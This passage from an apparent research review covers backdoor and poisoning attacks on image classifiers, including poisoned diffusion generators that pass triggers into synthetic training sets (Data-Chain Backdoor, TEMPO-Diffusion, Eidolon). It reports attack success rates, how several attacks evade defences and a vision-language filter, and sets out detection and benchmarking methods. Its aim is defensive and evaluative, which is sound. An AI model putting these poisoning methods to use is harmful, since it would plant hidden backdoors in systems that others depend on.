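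For detectors, the benchmark should report true and false positive rates, as Abbasi and colleagues recommend, based on many independently trained classifiers. If a detector flags none of ten clean classifiers, its actual false positive rate could still be about 25%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% requires testing 59 clean classifiers with none flagged. The clean classifiers also need to match the backdoored ones, because training on generated images can itself change a detector's score.

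For defences that repair a classifier, the most important figures are the real ASR and real clean accuracy before and after the repair. The share of triggered photographs that the classifier labels correctly also matters, since it shows whether the object still causes errors. As a baseline, a classifier trained without poison should go through the same repair.

Defences that filter the training data may detect edited poison by the traces the image generator leaves, and then fail on photographed poison. Adding edited images with correct labels and no trigger to the training set would reveal this problem, because a filter that relies on those traces would flag these images too.

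The benchmark should also state how many clean pictures the defender had, whether they were photographs, and how much computing time the defence took. Abbasi and colleagues also call for tests against attackers who know the defence and adapt to it. Wenger and colleagues have already tried a suitable adaptation for object triggers. They added correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas to the training set, and other accessories then activated the bandana backdoor much less often. A detector that searches a library of similar objects should be tested against this attack, with both photographed and generated bandanas.

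## Generated poisons without trigger objects, and poisoned generators

Generated images also play a role in two kinds of poisoning attack that need no physical trigger. An attacker can generate correctly labelled images that still mislead training. An attacker can also poison the generator itself, so that people who build datasets with it unknowingly plant a backdoor in their own classifiers. The second attack matters to anyone who uses synthetic images, including researchers who only want clean ones.

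### Correctly labelled pictures that mislead training

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) asked whether a backdoor needs wrong labels, which make an attack easy to notice. To demonstrate this, they hid 100 mislabelled pictures with a trigger among the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small pictures in ten classes. They trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and looked for training pictures whose labels it gave a low probability. About 20 of the 300 pictures with the lowest probabilities were poisoned, a share more than 30 times that in the whole training set.

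With only correctly labelled pictures, the ordinary attack achieved an ASR above 50% for just one of the ten classes, even when a quarter of the target class's pictures carried the trigger. To make the classifier rely on the trigger, Tsipras and colleagues made the poisoned pictures slightly harder to recognise, either with small adversarial changes or with a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator. With the adversarial changes, 75 poisoned pictures (0.15% of the training set) gave an ASR above 50% for half of the classes. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not noticeably change.

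The generated pictures worked less well, possibly because they were blurry. The classifier may have learned to use the trigger only in pictures with little other detail, so the detail in a sharp test picture outweighed it. An experiment with random noise supports this explanation, since a little noise in the poisoned pictures strengthened the attack and a lot weakened it.

*Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model to generate pictures that suited existing poisoning attacks better than randomly chosen real pictures did. In its backdoor tests, the trigger is a digital patch that the attacker adds only at test time, so no training picture contains it. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The first three attacks start from existing pictures.

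| Attack | 25 poisoned pictures | 50 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent attack (2019) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger attack | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Sleeper Agent | 13.4 | 29.1 |
| Guided diffusion | 35.3 | 47.7 |

The label-consistent attack's 1% doesn't contradict the 2019 results, because Tsipras and colleagues used at least 75 pictures in their successful attacks and tested under different conditions. The comparison with Sleeper Agent is more informative because Souri and colleagues built that backdoor attack on the same method.

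They also tried to make a classifier mislabel one particular picture without any trigger. With 50 poisoned pictures, they succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 20% for the best earlier attack. All the rates in this comparison are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten trials per setting. If so, the 95% intervals are about 40% to 89% for their attack and 6% to 51% for the earlier one, so theirs is probably better, but it is uncertain by how much.

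The paper's claim that the attacks "bypass all 7 defenses" is too strong. Neural Cleanse left the backdoor's ASR at 47.7%, but the other six defences lowered it. Spectral Signatures, which barely affected the photographed triggers of Wenger and colleagues, cut it to 16.2%. A common training method that blends pictures cut it to 24.4%. Adversarial neuron pruning cut it to 29.9% but also lowered accuracy by almost 10 points. Souri and colleagues tuned the defences to preserve accuracy, so a defender willing to lose more accuracy could probably lower the ASR further.

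### Why these pictures need a different test

Researchers have to check a generated tennis ball against photographs because it stands in for a real one. The generated images of Souri and colleagues are the same files an attacker would upload, and the attacker would later add the patch to image files. There is therefore no real object on which to measure a real ASR, and a trace left by the generator matters mainly because a defender might use it to find the poison.

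The researcher has to show instead that the labels look right to people and that the poison still works when someone else trains the classifier. To check the labels, Souri and colleagues asked annotators to classify 500 generated pictures and 500 ordinary ones. They classified 96.8% of the generated pictures and 93% of the ordinary ones correctly. This is good evidence that the generator produced the intended classes, but weaker evidence that the poison would escape notice, because the annotators saw the pictures before the attack's final changes and were asked to name the class, not to pick out anything odd.

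Changes in training can lower the attack success rate (ASR) as much as the use of photographs does for physical triggers. When the victim used a different network from the one the attacker had prepared for, the ASR with 50 pictures fell from 47.7% to an average of 21.4% over three networks. Tsipras and colleagues found that ordinary random cropping and flipping made a trigger in one corner almost useless. Studies of this kind should therefore vary the network, cropping and image compression, as studies of physical triggers vary the light and camera.

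Success on these tests says nothing about real objects, such as the tennis ball that worked poorly in Dao and colleagues' clean-label attacks.

### Generators that pass on a backdoor

A diffusion model can itself carry a backdoor. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) describes models that produce a picture of the attacker's choice when a trigger appears during generation, and warns of damage to every application that depends on such a model. A dataset builder would not normally supply the trigger, so the more relevant danger is a generator that contaminates pictures in response to ordinary requests.

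Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this danger in *Data-Chain Backdoor*. They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pictures in which one class, the target, carried a digital trigger, and then used the class names to generate pictures of all ten classes. The generated pictures showed the right classes, but those of the target class often reproduced the trigger. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated pictures, and tested it on real pictures with the trigger added.

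The table shows the ASR, in per cent, for this route and for ordinary poisoning of the classifier's training data. When all the target-class pictures used to train the generator carried the trigger, both routes had a poisoning rate of 5%, because the target class made up a tenth of the generated half of the classifier's data. When only half of those pictures carried it, the rate was 2.5%.

| Trigger | Ordinary, 5% | Through the generator, 5% | Ordinary, 2.5% | Through the generator, 2.5% |
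|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8 | 99.6 | 91.4 | 76.3 |
| Label-consistent | 67.3 | 72.2 | 36.2 | 14.1 |
| Narcissus | 98.8 | 63.3 | 97.9 | 58.6 |
| COMBAT | 97.7 | 75.0 | 93.3 | 63.5 |
| U-COMBAT | 97.7 | 79.8 | 93.3 | 65.2 |

The generator copied SIG, a simple striped pattern, well, but lost more of the fine detail in Narcissus and COMBAT. The range given in the paper's introduction, "about 60% to nearly 100%", is true only at the higher poisoning rate. At the lower rate, the range is 14% to 76%.

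A user would not have noticed the contamination from the usual measurements. Classifiers trained with the contaminated pictures were 94.2% to 94.6% accurate on ordinary pictures, slightly above the 93.8% for a classifier trained only on clean real ones. The FID, which compares generated pictures with real ones, was between 9.0 and 9.5, against 9.0 for a clean generator. The Inception Score changed, from 10.0 to 16.0 for SIG, but a user would probably take a higher score as a sign of better pictures.

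On larger pictures from ten ImageNet classes, the ASR was 67% with SIG and 52% with U-COMBAT. Adapting the public model Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave 64% with SIG and 47% with U-COMBAT, though with slightly stronger triggers at test time. In the same setting, adaptation without the researchers' special measures gave only 2.5% with COMBAT and produced poor pictures. A generator accidentally adapted on poisoned data may therefore be less dangerous than one poisoned on purpose, at least when the trigger is faint.

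Lu and colleagues tested two defences on classifiers trained with pictures from the adapted model. No fine-pruning setting gave both high accuracy and a low ASR, and Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoors. The paper presents these results only as graphs. Both defences inspect the finished classifier, but a dataset builder can also inspect the pictures.

### Two later attacks

*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) and *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026) studied the same danger. Al Nahian and colleagues call their attack Eidolon. The three studies differ in ways that matter for finding the contamination.

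| | Lu and colleagues | Aiken and colleagues | Al Nahian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's training pictures | Half real, half generated | Generated | A small real sample plus generated |
| Generated pictures with the trigger | Depends on the trigger; one class only | 3% to 29% of one class | About 5% of all pictures |
| Labels of those pictures | Correct | Wrong in two of three versions | Wrong |
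| ASR (%) | 14 to 99.6 | 18 to 100 | 91 to 99.9 on the attacked classes |

Aiken and colleagues trained generators for CIFAR-10, for a German traffic sign dataset, and for CALISA, their own dataset of Canadian and US signs. The trigger was a magenta square, which they chose because a program could count it easily. The attack success rate ranged from 18% to 96% in the version with correct labels and from 54% to 100% in the other two. Accuracy on ordinary test images was less than 5 points below that of classifiers trained on clean data.

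A few contaminated pictures were sometimes enough to backdoor a classifier. One CALISA generator drew the square in 2.7% of the pictures of one class, or about 27 of the 40,000 pictures across all 40 classes, yet the resulting classifier had an ASR of 100%. When the researchers used a faster sampling method with the same generator, the share rose slightly to 3.9%, but the ASR was only 54%. How dangerous a poisoned generator appears can therefore depend on the sampling method, which many papers treat as a matter of convenience.

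In one version of the attack, Aiken and colleagues wanted the square to affect pictures of only one class, but it also made the classifiers mislabel pictures of other classes. They conclude that the method isn't yet suitable for such narrow attacks.

Eidolon starts from Stable Diffusion and mainly aims to show that one poisoned generator can affect many different classifiers. On CIFAR-10, Al Nahian and colleagues report an average ASR of 98.5% across seven networks, and the extra pictures raised the networks' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The attack also worked on newer versions of the generator. The ASR was 97% with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and, for one pair of classes, 91% with Stable Diffusion 3, where some pictures looked grainy.

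Eidolon's poisoned images carry wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat", so a person could spot them, but an automatic check would often miss them. When the researchers asked BLIP, a vision-language model, whether each of 180 poisoned images contained the object named in its label, 97% passed. This is a serious problem for datasets filtered only by yes-or-no questions to such a model, because the trigger can mislead the filter as well as the classifier.

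A defence that passes every test picture through a clean diffusion model lowered the attack success rate from 99.8% to 18.7%, but it also lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 52.6%.

### Why a clean control set may not be clean

In these laboratory demonstrations, the researchers poisoned the generators themselves, so the results are not evidence that popular generators are contaminated. But researchers often use versions modified by third parties, as Yang and colleagues did with Realistic Vision. Nothing suggests that Realistic Vision is poisoned, though few users could tell if it were. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) that a model is hard to verify because several independent parties may modify and redistribute it in turn.

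Suppose a researcher trains ten classifiers on generated pictures without tennis balls, to measure how often a detector raises false alarms. If the generator adds a faint pattern to its pictures of dogs, all ten "clean" classifiers may have a backdoor. A detector that flags them would be right, but the researcher would record ten false alarms, making the detector look less precise than it is. The same contamination would also put a second backdoor into classifiers meant to respond only to the ball.

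The researcher should therefore record the generator's version, who published it, which model they started from, who modified it, and where the file came from. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, lets others confirm that they have the same copy. If the publisher lists the original's hash, researchers can also detect a copy that differs from it, but a matching hash doesn't show that the original is clean. The record should also cover the text encoder, because Eidolon alters it, and the exact prompts, because particular words or misspellings activate the contamination.

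### Looking for contamination in the pictures

A person who examines a random sample will probably find a visible trigger if the sample is large enough. If a share $r$ of the pictures carries it, a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

pictures. For the CALISA generator with a rate of 2.7%, that is 110 pictures of the affected class. The researcher doesn't know which class that is, so checking all 40 would take 4,400. With Eidolon, a contamination rate of only 0.5% still gave an ASR of 50%, and finding one such picture would require a sample of about 600.

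A faint pattern is hard to see in a single picture, but averaging all the pictures of a class can reveal it if it stays in the same place, because the subjects and backgrounds largely average out. If the brightness at one point has a standard deviation of 60 on a scale of 0 to 255, the average over 1,000 pictures has a standard deviation of only about 2. A fixed pattern of strength 10 could then stand out, especially when compared with the average from another generator. This check would miss a trigger that moves or changes from picture to picture.

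Programs that inspect the generator itself are improving, but their results should be interpreted cautiously. In *STEDiff*, Pan and colleagues (2026) report detecting up to 99.8% of backdoors in text-to-image models, which is a best case. *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark with nine attacks and four defences for diffusion models, allows fairer comparisons. Aiken and colleagues tested ELIJAH, a defence that tries to reconstruct a generator's trigger. At its original setting, it recovered a trigger in 0 of 15 attempts on CIFAR-10, 15 of 15 on the German signs and 12 of 15 on CALISA. But a trigger counted as recovered if it only produced the square more often than usual. Each attempt also left 512 pictures to inspect, so five attempts for each of CALISA's 40 classes would produce 102,400 pictures.

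### Comparing generators

A more practical check is to build the control set twice, using generators from independent publishers. Two modified versions of Stable Diffusion are a poor choice because both could inherit a backdoor from the same base model. The researcher then trains several classifiers on each set and compares the two groups' accuracy on photographs and detector scores for each class.

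Low accuracy on one class can be a sign of poisoning. Tsipras and colleagues found that when every training picture of a class carried the trigger, the classifier came to depend on the trigger and failed on ordinary pictures of that class. A classifier trained only on synthetic images could fail in the same way on photographs of dogs. Adding real pictures to the training set would probably hide this sign, as the high accuracy in Lu and colleagues' experiments suggests.

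Detector results can differ between two clean generators because the generators differ in quality and variety. Even the backdoor-free classifiers of Yang and colleagues had higher anomaly indices with edited pictures than with generated ones. Matching results don't rule out poisoning either, since Neural Cleanse missed the backdoors that Lu and colleagues passed through their generator. A third control group of classifiers, trained only on photographs from a trusted source, helps with both problems. If a detector flags "dog" in most classifiers trained on one generator's images, but in none trained on the other generator's images or the photographs, the researcher should examine the first generator's dog images before counting the alarms as false.
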